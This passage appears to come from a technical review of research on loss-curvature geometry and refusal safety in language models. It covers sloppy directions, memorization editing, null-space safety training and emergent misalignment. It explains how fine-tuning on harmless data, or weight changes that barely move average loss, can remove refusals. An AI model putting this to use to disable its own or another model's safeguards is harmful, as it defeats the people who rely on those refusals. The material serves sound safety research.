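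The warning about missing details applies only partly to language models. Brown's parameters are estimates of something in a cell, which may contain reactions that the model lacks. A language model's weights are themselves the mechanism that produces a refusal, so nothing is missing. The warning does apply to simplified versions of a language model, such as a compressed copy or a quadratic approximation of its loss. If the simplified version lacks something that refusals need, adjusting what remains may not restore them.

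White and colleagues also mention a less ambitious strategy, which is to choose experiments that depend on the same parameter combinations as the desired prediction. To predict refusals, this means measuring curvature on requests that the model should refuse.

### An average over kinds of input

The average loss over a mixture of inputs is a weighted sum, L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …, where wₖ is the share of inputs of kind k and Lₖ is the average loss on them. Differentiating twice gives the same weighted sum for the Hessians, so the curvature along a direction u of length 1 is

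uᵀHu = w₁(uᵀH₁u) + w₂(uᵀH₂u) + …

Fisher matrices combine in the same way, so a kind of input that makes up a small share of the mixture contributes little to the average curvature, even if its own curvature is high.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is a harmful request and that, along some direction, the curvature is 0.001 on ordinary text and 50 on harmful requests. The average curvature is

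0.9999 × 0.001 + 0.0001 × 50 ≈ 0.006

The stiffest direction in the model has an average curvature of 100. The table shows what the quadratic formula predicts for a step of 0.5.

| Direction and inputs (invented numbers) | Curvature | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| This direction, ordinary text | 0.001 | 0.000125 |
| This direction, harmful requests | 50 | 6.25 |
| This direction, the mixture | 0.006 | 0.00075 |
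| Stiffest direction, the mixture | 100 | 12.5 |

A rise of 6.25 divides the typical probability of the reference refusal by about 500. A rise of 0.00075 in average loss would be hard to notice, and most tests would show an even smaller rise. A random sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of containing no harmful requests, and the estimated rise is then only 0.000125.

The direction is sloppy, since its average curvature is about 17,000 times lower than that of the stiffest direction. But this label depends on how common harmful requests are in the input mixture. If one input in 500 were a harmful request, the direction's average curvature would be about 0.1, a thousandth of the highest, which is roughly the threshold Chis and colleagues use for calling a model sloppy.

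Average loss barely changes in the example for two reasons. Harmful requests are rare, so the damage to refusals adds only 0.000625 to the average, and ordinary text is insensitive to this direction. Rarity alone wouldn't make the direction sloppy. If the curvature on ordinary text were 1, the same step would still add 6.25 to the loss on harmful requests, but it would add about 0.126 to average loss, nearly all of it from ordinary text. Someone watching average loss would then see that something had gone wrong, though not that the model had lost its refusals.

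The average Fisher curvature also limits how large the curvature on harmful requests can be. Fisher curvature is never negative, so harmful requests can't contribute more than the total. If they make up one input in 10,000 and the average curvature is 0.006, their own average is at most 60. If the overall average is zero, so is theirs. This limit doesn't apply if the sample contains no harmful requests, as is probably true of the Wikipedia articles that researchers often use. It also doesn't apply to the Hessian, because negative curvature on some inputs can cancel positive curvature on others.

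Springer and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a skill's sensitive directions as the leading eigenvectors of that skill's own Fisher matrix, no matter how rarely people use the skill.

### Where the quadratic estimate fails

The formula assumes that the curvature stays the same along the whole step, which is unlikely for a step of 0.5 in a direction with a curvature of 50.

To see why, suppose that on every harmful request the model chooses between a token that begins a refusal, with probability 0.99, and one that begins an answer. A step of length s multiplies the odds of answering by eᵍˢ, where g is a constant. The loss on the refusal is then

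log(1 + eᵍˢ/99)

The curvature of the loss at the starting point is 0.99 × 0.01 × g², so a curvature of 50 requires g to be about 71. The loss also has a slope there, because the model could still become more certain of refusing. Even with this slope included, the quadratic formula is about 12% too low for a step of 0.014, and the error grows for larger steps.

At a step of about 0.065, answering becomes more likely than refusing, while average loss has risen by only 0.00007. At 0.5, the exact rise in the loss on harmful requests is about 31, five times the estimate of 6.25. For very long steps the estimate is too high instead, because it grows with the square of the distance while the exact loss grows linearly. A step of 0.5 in the opposite direction lowers the loss on harmful requests by 0.01, because the model becomes almost certain to refuse.

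The quadratic estimate therefore predicts the size of the damage poorly, and it doesn't show which way along a direction is dangerous. In this simple case, correcting it strengthens the argument, because refusals fail after a smaller weight change than the formula predicts. In a real network, the odds won't follow such a regular rule, and ordinary loss may also start to rise faster as the weights move.

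Researchers who use curvature to guide training have to allow for this. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) took a small network that recognized handwritten digits and trained it to recognize clothes as well, recalculating the curvature whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%. For language models, which are rarely at a minimum of the loss, they replaced the Hessian with a matrix equivalent to the Fisher matrix.

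### Memorized passages are sharp alone and flat on average

Memorization in language models is a real counterpart to the invented example. Earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorized passage has high curvature. Reciting the passage depends on precise values of some weights, so a small change to them can spoil it. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found that when the loss is averaged over many passages, the directions used for memorization are instead flatter than most.

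This can happen because the weighted sum gives little weight to rare text. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each memorized passage makes up one millionth of the text and depends on its own direction, with a curvature of 100. The average curvature along each of these directions is 0.0001. A direction that every passage uses, with a curvature of only 1, has an average curvature of 1, which makes it 10,000 times as stiff. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, from the research company Goodfire, explains that a flat direction is one that affects the loss on very few examples.

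Merullo and colleagues studied OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data are public. They used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which describes the Fisher matrix of each weight matrix with two much smaller matrices. If a is the list of numbers that enters the weight matrix and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers that leave it, the two matrices are

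A = average of aaᵀ, G = average of ggᵀ

An eigenvector v of A and an eigenvector u of G together define a component uvᵀ, a pattern of change to the whole weight matrix. Its estimated curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues. A component is therefore stiff if the model's inputs often activate it and the output is sensitive to the result.

They calculated A and G from about 20 million tokens of training data. They then compared how strongly the components respond to memorized text and to other text, to check whether the components separate the two. At the input of layer 22, the flattest half of the components responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the stiffest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text.

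Then they removed the flat components from two weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. They kept the stiffest components, which together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They used known memorized passages to decide which layers to edit and how much to remove, but the edit itself doesn't use a list of passages to forget.

### What the flat components were doing

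Merullo and colleagues selected test passages that the unedited model had memorized, so it could reproduce nearly all of them word for word. For the training passages, the model was given 64 tokens and had to produce the next 48. For historical quotations, it had to produce the last eight tokens.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
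| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| TriviaQA with a relevant article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Science questions with a relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| Logical deduction with seven objects | 32.8% | 30.4% |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
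| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

Recitation almost disappeared, arithmetic and factual memory got worse, and logical reasoning stayed about the same. In one school math problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as the original did up to the sum 20 + 80 + 160, then answered 220 instead of 260. On a harder exam, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

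Accuracy fell most on rare facts. The model's accuracy at naming the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to the original, but its accuracy at naming the largest city in a country barely changed. The weighted sum would lead us to expect this if rare facts have their own directions, because few passages would then contribute to the curvature along them. However, the ranking of facts by frequency is only approximate.

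Merullo and colleagues found a similar result in image classifiers. They trained one with random labels on 10% of the images, and it could learn those labels only by memorizing them. After the edit, the share of these images it gave the random label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share it labeled correctly rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%.

### How far the memorization result carries over

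Merullo and colleagues show that flat components can matter a great deal for particular tasks, but not that this damage is invisible in average loss. Their edit raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.04 to 22.84, a rise of 0.18 in average loss. One of the better 4-bit rounding methods added less than that to Llama 3.1 8B, 0.14. Each flat component may still be negligible on its own, because the edit removed a great many at once and small increases add up. For example, ten million changes that each add 0.00000001 to the loss add 0.1 in total.

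Measuring curvature also made little difference to suppressing recitation in this model, so its role is less clear than the main result suggests. When Merullo and colleagues removed components by size instead of curvature, recitation fell to 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for quotations, with a slightly lower perplexity of 22.49. They suggest that the two rankings may largely agree, though they didn't test this directly. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the image classifier, where removal by size raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8%.

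K-FAC treats each weight matrix separately, the kind of shortcut that Granziol and Juarev found unreliable. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors may also affect its estimates for the flattest components. They add that some flat components may perform precise computations for tasks like arithmetic rather than store memorized answers.

They did not test refusals, and no published study seems to apply the same edit to a safety-trained model and count how many harmful requests it answers. The edit might or might not weaken refusals. Few ordinary passages call for a refusal, just as few call for a given rare fact, so the components that matter for refusals might look flat on pretraining text. But refusals of many different requests seem to share a mechanism, whereas each memorized passage has its own directions. If harmful requests share one direction with a curvature of 50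 and make up one input in 10,000, they contribute 0.005 to the average. A memorized passage with the same curvature that appears once in a million inputs contributes 0.00005, so an edit that removes it might leave refusals intact. Refusals might also survive because they use many of the weights that other tasks need, as Wei and colleagues found, and some of these weights may lie in stiff components.

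The experiment would take little compute by current standards. It should include a milder version of the edit that leaves average loss almost unchanged, because we would learn little about sloppy directions from a model that lost much of its general ability along with its refusals.

### Changing behaviour along flat directions

Researchers can also train a model to change its behaviour while moving its weights only along the flat directions, rather than removing what lies in them. Ikram and colleagues did this to teach Llama 3 8B Instruct 3,000 new answers to factual questions. They first used K-FAC to measure curvature on Wikipedia text in five layers. Then, at each training step, they removed the part of the gradient along stiff components.

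| Llama 3 8B Instruct | New answers given | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.1% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 73.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 69.3% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning along flat directions | 80.5% | 69.5% | 67.9% | 76.0% |

The new answers appeared less often, 57.4% of the time, when the prompt didn't clearly call for a short answer. Still, a change that left general ability almost intact altered the model's answers to thousands of particular questions. The ICML 2026 version of *CrispEdit* extends the claim to tasks in which a model unlearns something for safety reasons, again with an average loss of general ability below 1%.

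Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied a stricter version of the idea to safety training. A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If a change Δ to the matrix satisfies Δx = 0 for every input the layer receives on general tasks, the layer's output on those tasks stays exactly the same. For instance, if the third number in x is always zero on general tasks, changing the weights that multiply it has no effect on those tasks, but it does change the layer's output for a harmful request where the third number isn't zero.

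If every layer satisfies this rule, the model behaves as before on the general tasks, however large the change, because each layer receives the same input and produces the same output. Such directions are degenerate for those tasks. Ikram and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the curvature of a single layer, and add that many other directions with zero curvature don't satisfy the rule.

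In practice, inputs are rarely exactly zero along any direction, so Niu and colleagues allowed weight changes along directions in which the inputs were very small. They found these directions using 1,000 examples of everyday instructions, mathematics and code. They then trained two models on about 11,000 prompts from a safety dataset, using another model to reward safe responses.

| Model and training | Harmful-response rate, HarmBench | Harmful-response rate, SORRY-Bench | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
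|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 7.50% | 34.15% | 63.8% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, after training | 0.18% | 16.81% | 63.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 13.83% | 41.88% | 71.7% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after training | 0.50% | 19.54% | 71.7% | 82.0% |

A few general scores did fall, such as Llama's on open-ended instructions, from 96.2% to 93.2%. Stricter limits on the method's changes preserved general ability better but improved safety less, which suggests that the flattest directions alone were not enough to get the full safety benefit.

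The closest evidence that a direction in a real language model can be negligible for general tasks and important for safety comes from the trained Llama model. A step that exactly reverses its last round of training hardly affects general knowledge or mathematics, but doubles the harmful-response rate on SORRY-Bench. Part of this model's safety therefore depends on a direction that is nearly flat for general tasks.

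Niu and colleagues put that part of the model's safety in those directions by restricting their training to them. The original models already refused most HarmBench requests, and their developers had trained those refusals without this restriction. The experiment doesn't show which directions the earlier refusals depend on. Niu and colleagues also defined general tasks by a sample of 1,000 examples, which is narrower than ordinary text.

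A looser restriction on training would support a weaker conclusion. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) removes from each safety update only the part that lies along the gradients of a few general-ability losses. The remaining update doesn't change these losses to first order, but their curvature along it may still be high. The paper notes that its guarantee is local and doesn't cover every ability.

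Refusals may also end up in flat directions without anyone intending it. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach and colleagues compared how the loss on harmful content varies around models' weights before and after fine-tuning, and found that its shape was largely preserved. They take this to mean that fine-tuning shifts safety to less influential parts of weight space instead of erasing it. But the similar shape is only indirect evidence of such a shift, and a part of weight space can matter little for one set of inputs and a lot for another.

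The argument from weighted sums shows that a direction can have little effect on average loss even when refusals depend on it, and Niu and colleagues built a model in which something close to this is true. We can't infer from either result how common such directions are in models with ordinary safety training. To find out, researchers need to measure the curvature of the same model along the same directions on both ordinary text and harmful requests. Guo and colleagues measure it on harmful requests. Researchers also need to move the weights and count refusals, because curvature at the starting point isn't enough to determine how far the weights can move before the model complies.

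## Is safety stiff, sloppy or separate when it is measured directly?

Three recent studies examined the geometry of safety in the weights of real language models, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Guo and colleagues found that refusals depend on a few stiff directions, and that safety training makes even these flatter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found that none of the directions along which models become broadly misaligned is degenerate. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found no subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations) that is specific to safety.

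Much of the conflict disappears once one sees that they studied different directions and measured different things along them.

| Study | Directions | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | The stiffest for refusals and, separately, the stiffest for science questions | Curvature, each on its own task |
| Nadaf | Those along which fine-tuning on bad advice moved a model | Change in the model's predictions on reference text |
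| Ponkshe and colleagues | Those along which safety training moved the weights furthest | Effect of fine-tuning restricted to them |

### Curvature on refusals

Guo and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which already refuse most harmful requests, and trained each further on either 256 or 10,000 safety examples. The larger set pairs harmful requests with refusals from GPT-4o. After this training, the models answered none of the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark.

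To measure safety curvature, they computed the empirical Fisher matrix of each weight matrix on 100 requests from the larger set, each paired with its refusal. They then did the same with 100 SciQ questions, each paired with its correct answer.

Before the extra training, the model's curvature was more concentrated for refusals than for science questions. The table shows how much of the sum of the 64 largest eigenvalues comes from the stiffest directions.

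| Directions | Refusals | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Stiffest one, average | 49.1% | 27.1% |
| Stiffest five, average | 65.7% | 51.6% |
| Stiffest one, layer 30 (near the output) | 71.8% | 22.3% |

This fits the earlier evidence that safety curvature is uneven. But some concentration is inevitable with so few examples, because 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues and a feed-forward matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has nearly 59 million weights. So only the difference between the two columns is informative.

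Wording may also explain part of the difference. The stiffest direction would account for 100% of the sum if all 100 gradients pointed the same way, and for 1/64, or 1.6%, if they were perpendicular and equally long. Refusals tend to start with similar words, which makes their gradients alike, whereas answers to science questions vary. Refusals may therefore really depend on few directions, but so would any stock reply. Measuring curvature on harmless questions that all have the same kind of answer would help settle this.

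### Does safety training flatten the curvature?

After the extra safety training, the largest eigenvalue was about a hundred times smaller in most layers. Guo and colleagues conclude that safety training makes the safety geometry flatter. This makes the fragility of refusals puzzling, because the quadratic formula implies that with a hundredth of the curvature, the weights could move ten times as far before refusals degraded by the same amount.

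Part of the flattening may come from the measurement method. Suppose again that the model produces either a refusal token, with probability p, or a token that begins an answer. Suppose also that moving along some direction changes the log-odds of refusal at a rate g. The slope of log p along that direction is then (1 − p)g, so the empirical Fisher curvature is (1 − p)²g². The true Fisher curvature, which averages over the model's own outputs, is p(1 − p)g².

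| Probability of refusing | Empirical Fisher curvature | True Fisher curvature | Distance to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01g² | 0.09g² | 2.2/g |
| 0.99 | 0.0001g² | 0.0099g² | 4.6/g |
| 0.999 | 0.000001g² | 0.000999g² | 6.9/g |

If training raised the probability of refusing from 0.9 to 0.99 while the weights influenced the odds exactly as strongly as before, the empirical curvature would fall a hundredfold and the true curvature ninefold. But the weights could move only about twice as far before the model became more likely to answer than to refuse. A confident refusal therefore looks very flat by empirical curvature even though it is not very far from failing.

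The problem is worst for requests the model was trained on, because it fits those refusals best. Guo and colleagues measured curvature on such requests, after five training passes through them. Vanishing gradients could therefore account for much of the hundredfold drop, though nobody has checked how much. Measuring curvature on new harmful requests, with answers sampled from the model, would be fairer. Sampled answers give an estimate of the true Fisher matrix, which the theoretical part of their paper already uses.

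### After 100 harmless examples

Guo and colleagues then trained all the weights of each model on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, for five passes.

| Model and extra safety training | Harmful-response rate, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 6.2% → 75.4% | 68.6% → 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 256 examples | 0% → 85.7% | 66.5% → 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 10,000 examples | 0% → 59.6% | 63.1% → 47.2% |
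| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 7.3% → 63.6% | 74.3% → 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 256 examples | 0% → 72.4% | 74.0% → 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 10,000 examples | 0% → 67.5% | 73.7% → 68.7% |

The paper describes the loss of general ability as limited, which is truer of Qwen than of Llama. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The Llama model that came to answer 85.7% of harmful requests lost a third of its MMLU advantage over guessing. The Qwen model with 256 safety examples is a clearer example of safety being lost with little loss of general ability, since it came to answer 72.4% of harmful requests but lost only three points on MMLU.

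During fine-tuning, the safety curvature of the feed-forward block's output matrix rose 11.2-fold in the last layer but kept falling in the middle layers. In a comparison model trained on science questions and then on the same kind of harmless data, the last-layer curvature on science questions rose only 1.2-fold.

Lower confidence alone can't explain the difference between layers. In the simple example, the factor (1 − p)² is the same for every layer, so lower confidence would raise the curvature in all of them. The layers' influence on refusals must also have changed.

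Guo and colleagues argue that the sharpening near the output explains the fragility, because small changes along a stiff direction do a lot of damage. Springer and colleagues likewise predict that the damage from a small change depends mainly on how much of it lies along stiff safety directions. However, the sharpening was measured only after the model had lost many of its refusals, so that loss could have caused the sharpening. Showing that the sharpening comes first would require tracking curvature during fine-tuning, while the model still refuses.

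Low-rank updates and ASAM, a training method that guides the weights toward flat regions, both reduced the damage from fine-tuning on 100 examples, with low-rank updates helping more. With low-rank updates, harmful-response rates were 0.1% to 24.5% after 100 examples but 9.1% to 58.8% after 5,000. ASAM's benefit also mostly shrank with 5,000 examples. Guo and colleagues attribute both methods' benefits to less sharpening near the output, though low-rank updates may also just have moved the weights in less harmful directions.

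### Does the refusal signal survive?

Guo and colleagues believe that fine-tuning leaves most of the safety mechanism intact and breaks only its last step, and they tested this in several ways. If they are right, changes along a few directions near the output could be enough to disable refusals.

The researchers first used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state after each layer into scores for the next token. They compared the best-scoring refusal token with the best-scoring token for complying. In the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples, the refusal token overtook the complying token in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the complying score rose earlier and went higher. Something that favours refusal evidently survives fine-tuning. Running the same test on harmless requests would show whether it still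 responds to harm in particular.

Next, they copied internal states from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of refusal's lead over compliance, and copying in the opposite direction removed the lead. They conclude that the last layer is the main cause of the change.

That conclusion is too strong, because copying the last layer's state would restore nearly the whole lead wherever in the network the damage had occurred. Only a normalization step and one matrix follow that layer, so its state almost completely determines the scores for the next token. Copying the states of earlier layers is more informative. It restored less of the lead, but the amount grew with depth, which suggests that changes in the later layers matter as well.

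A third test made the fine-tuned Llama models start every reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This cut the harmful-response rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. Some improvement was expected, since almost any language model is likely to continue an apology with a refusal. But the phrase cut the rate by a much larger proportion in the model with more safety training, which suggests that fine-tuning had left some of that training in place.

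Refusals also came back quickly. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought the harmful-response rate back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. This repair did little for general knowledge. One Llama model's MMLU score rose from 30.6% to 32.7%, still not far above guessing. Refusals may be easy to relearn because the old mechanism survives, or because refusing is easy to learn. Comparing these models with one that never had safety training would help distinguish the two explanations, as would checking whether the repaired models still answer harmless requests.

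Research on activations gives the idea some independent support. *HARC* (2026) describes earlier work that found separate directions for recognizing a harmful request and for refusing it. The recognition direction appears at the last token of the user's request, and the refusal direction appears at a token after the request. A model could therefore recognize harm and still fail to refuse.

### A test for zero curvature

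Refusing harmful requests is only one part of safety. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned on insecure code could give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. One explanation is that models represent what kind of author is writing, and that bad training data changes this author. In its strongest form, this explanation predicts a degenerate direction, along which the author's character could change without increasing ordinary loss.

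Nadaf looked for such a direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using three fine-tuned versions that other researchers had published. These had been trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. Nadaf took the main directions of their weight changes in two kinds of weight matrix in layers 12 to 35 and combined them into eight shared directions. Eight random directions in the same matrices served as a control.

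Although the directions come from misaligned models, the loss is not a safety loss. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions and those of a copy that has moved a distance ε along one direction, averaged over 64 reference passages of 512 tokens. This divergence is zero at the original weights and can't be negative, so the original model is exactly at a minimum. For small distances, the loss follows

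L(ε) ≈ cε^β

If the curvature is not zero, β is 2. For a degenerate direction, β is larger.

Nadaf measured the loss at distances of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Each doubling of the distance multiplied the loss by about 4, as expected if β is 2, whereas fourth-power growth would have multiplied it by 16. The median exponent was 2.001 for the eight directions and 2.002 for the random ones. The fitting procedure could detect fourth-power growth, since it returned 4.00 for an artificial fourth-power curve.

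These directions are therefore not degenerate for the reference passages. They could still be sloppy if the constant c, which sets the size of the loss, is very small, because the exponent β describes only how the loss grows with ε. For example, a loss of 0.000001ε² also has an exponent of 2.

### Stiffer than average

Nadaf also estimated that the total curvature over the eight directions was 6.92 times the total over the random ones. The curvature also varied more among the eight. The stiffest was about 21 times as stiff as the flattest, compared with about 4 times for the random directions.

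The figure of 6.92 is a rough estimate of relative curvature because it is based on the squared gradient of the loss. The gradient is zero at the minimum, and close to the minimum its square grows with the square of the curvature, so a ratio of 6.92 in squared gradients might mean a ratio of only about 2.6 in curvature. A different estimate, based on the average loss during a random walk around the original weights, gave a ratio of 9.91, but it used different settings for the two sets of directions. Both estimates suggest that the eight directions are stiffer than average.

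In a sloppy model, a direction can have more curvature than random directions and still be sloppy. Random directions have roughly the average curvature, and Nadaf did not compare the eight directions with the stiffest ones in the model. In the ten-class image classifier described earlier, a direction with seven times the median curvature would still be almost 9,000 times flatter than the stiffest direction. It would count as sloppy by the threshold some researchers use, which is one thousandth of the stiffest direction's curvature.

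Directions from harmless fine-tuning might be just as stiff. Training lowers the loss fastest by changing what the model predicts, so any fine-tuning may favour directions that affect predictions more than random directions do. Nadaf lists this comparison among the experiments still to be done.

The evidence that these eight directions matter for misalignment is also fairly weak. In Nadaf's most striking result, removing a subspace of the model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. But the first intervention also removed the narrow behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach, such as giving reckless financial advice.

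The effect was much smaller in weight space. Normally, 17% of the squared length of the weight change from fine-tuning lay in the eight directions, about a hundred times more than chance. Keeping the change out of those directions lowered the rate of misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9% and made the model worse at playing a villain on request. Nadaf thinks the activation subspace and the weight directions are part of the same structure, but has not measured how much they overlap.

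### Looking for a safety subspace

If safety had its own subspace of weight space, developers could protect that subspace during fine-tuning and let everything else change. Some proposed defences assume that safety training changes the weights most within this subspace, so that those changes reveal where it is. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights.

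For each weight matrix, the pretrained weights are subtracted from the safety-trained ones, and the difference is split into simple components, ordered from largest to smallest. Each component has an output direction u, the pattern it adds to the matrix's output. The output directions of the k largest components define the candidate safety subspace.

They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful exchanges. If T is the resulting change to a weight matrix, the part of it that lies in the candidate subspace is

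PT, where P = u₁u₁ᵀ + … + uₖuₖᵀ

The tested subspace contained the same share of the harmful weight change as of the mathematical one, and no more of either than a random subspace would. With a quarter of the directions, it held about a quarter of each change's squared length. A subspace specific to safety should contain much of the harmful change and little of the mathematical one.

The main directions of safety training still had more effect than random ones. In Llama 2 7B, harmful fine-tuning raised the average harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41 on a five-point scale. When the researchers kept only the part of the weight change in the main quarter of directions, the score rose to 2.34, an increase 36% as large as the full one. The next table gives the same calculation for all five models.

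| Model | Mathematics, main directions | Mathematics, random directions | Harmfulness, main directions | Harmfulness, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike. This fits the two smallest models, but in the three larger ones the main directions seem to amplify harmful learning more. That difference is uncertain because the mathematics scores are rounded to the nearest point. The full gain in Qwen2.5 7B was only seven points, so its mathematics shares could be off by more than ten percentage points. The main directions may therefore be somewhat more relevant to safety than Ponkshe and colleagues conclude,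 but they clearly affect other learning too.

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to filter out harm. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful exchanges, then removed the part of the resulting change that lay along the main directions of safety training. The models became less harmful but also lost mathematical skill. Removing random directions instead reduced harmfulness at a similar rate, with less loss of mathematical skill.

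### Which changes overlap?

The candidate subspace might simply be the wrong one, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared weight changes with each other. For each change, they took enough of its main output directions to account for a chosen share of its squared length. If the columns of Q and R are the directions for two changes, their overlap is

‖QᵀR‖² / k

where ‖QᵀR‖² is the sum of the squared entries and k is the number of directions in the smaller set. The overlap is 1 if one set lies entirely within the other and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random sets of 40 directions out of 4,096 would have an overlap of about 0.01.

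The weight changes from harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with those from mathematical fine-tuning. If refusals had their own subspace, we would expect harmful fine-tuning to overlap most with safety training, because one reduces refusals and the other increases them. The overlap with mathematical fine-tuning may be partly because both fine-tuning runs started from the same model and used similar training settings, whereas the developers' safety training started from the pretrained model.

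That explanation doesn't work for another result. The researchers also did their own safety training, using only safe examples from the BeaverTails dataset. The resulting weight change overlapped more with mathematical fine-tuning than with harmful fine-tuning, even though the harmful examples also came from BeaverTails. But this safety training lowered the harmfulness score of Llama 2 7B only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's chat version scored 1.74. A weight change that improves safety so little may not reveal much about where safety lies in the weights. The researchers got similar results with a method that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

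They also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce activations in overlapping subspaces. This is compatible with the evidence for a refusal direction. The overlap measure mainly reflects the directions along which activations vary most, and a direction can determine whether a model refuses while accounting for little of the total variation.

### Size of change is not curvature

Ponkshe and colleagues rank directions by how far safety training moved the weights along them, but the effect of a movement on the loss also depends on the curvature. Suppose safety training moved the weights by 10 along a direction with a safety curvature of 0.001, and by 0.1 along one with a safety curvature of 100. By the quadratic formula, reversing the first movement would add ½ × 0.001 × 10² = 0.05 to the loss on refusals, and reversing the second would add ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. The second movement has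 ten times the effect, but a ranking by size would put it far below the first because it is a hundred times shorter. The tests therefore don't show whether stiff safety directions are separate from stiff directions for other tasks.

The projection also sorts weight changes by their effect on a matrix's output, regardless of which inputs trigger that effect. If one component responds to harmful requests and another to mathematics problems, but both add the same pattern to the output, the projection keeps or removes them together, even though they are different directions in weight space. Niu and colleagues instead separated directions by their inputs, and their restricted training improved refusals with little effect on general tasks. Safety and general ability may therefore be partly separable even if they share output directions.

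This also helps to reconcile the overlap results with the small set of weights that matter mainly for refusals. Wei and colleagues left weights that general tasks need out of that set, but the main directions of safety training were not filtered this way. Developers usually teach a model to follow instructions in the same stage as safety training, so most of the largest changes probably serve general purposes. The part specific to refusals could be among the smaller changes.

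The two results also concern different interventions. Removing weights shows which weights refusals depend on, while fine-tuning can disable refusals by changing other weights, as the freezing experiment showed. The evidence is consistent with some weights mattering mainly for refusals, even though protecting those weights doesn't preserve refusals. If so, a defence that looks for one separate safety subspace is unlikely to work well.

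### The missing comparison

None of these three studies measures curvature on ordinary text and on harmful requests along the same directions, and no other published study seems to have done so. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* comes closest. Bach and colleagues built two directions from Llama 3 8B Instruct's gradients on harmful and harmless inputs. They moved the weights along these directions to 400 grid points and measured the loss on harmful content and on general instructions at each point.

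However, they used the maps to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. The pattern of curvature changed by 1.46% for harmful content and by 20.37% for general instructions. These figures come from correlations, which ignore scale, so they don't show which kind of text had the higher curvature. If fine-tuning divided the curvature by a hundred at every point, the reported change would be zero. The curvature of their loss on harmful content also differs from safety curvature, which uses refusals as the reference answers.

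The comparison needs no large matrix. For a direction u of length 1, the Fisher curvature is

uᵀFu = average of (u · ∇log p)²

where ∇log p is the gradient of the log-probability of an answer. This requires one gradient per example, and it gives the curvature along the same direction for any set of inputs. Guo and colleagues computed gradients for both refusals and science questions, so they could apply the formula to the stiffest refusal direction and the science gradients. A fuller test would use ordinary text, harmful requests that the model had not seen in training, and answers drawn from the model. It should also include the stiffest directions for ordinary text, because without them one can't tell whether a refusal direction is sloppy.

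## Why does harmless fine-tuning move a model towards directions that matter for safety?

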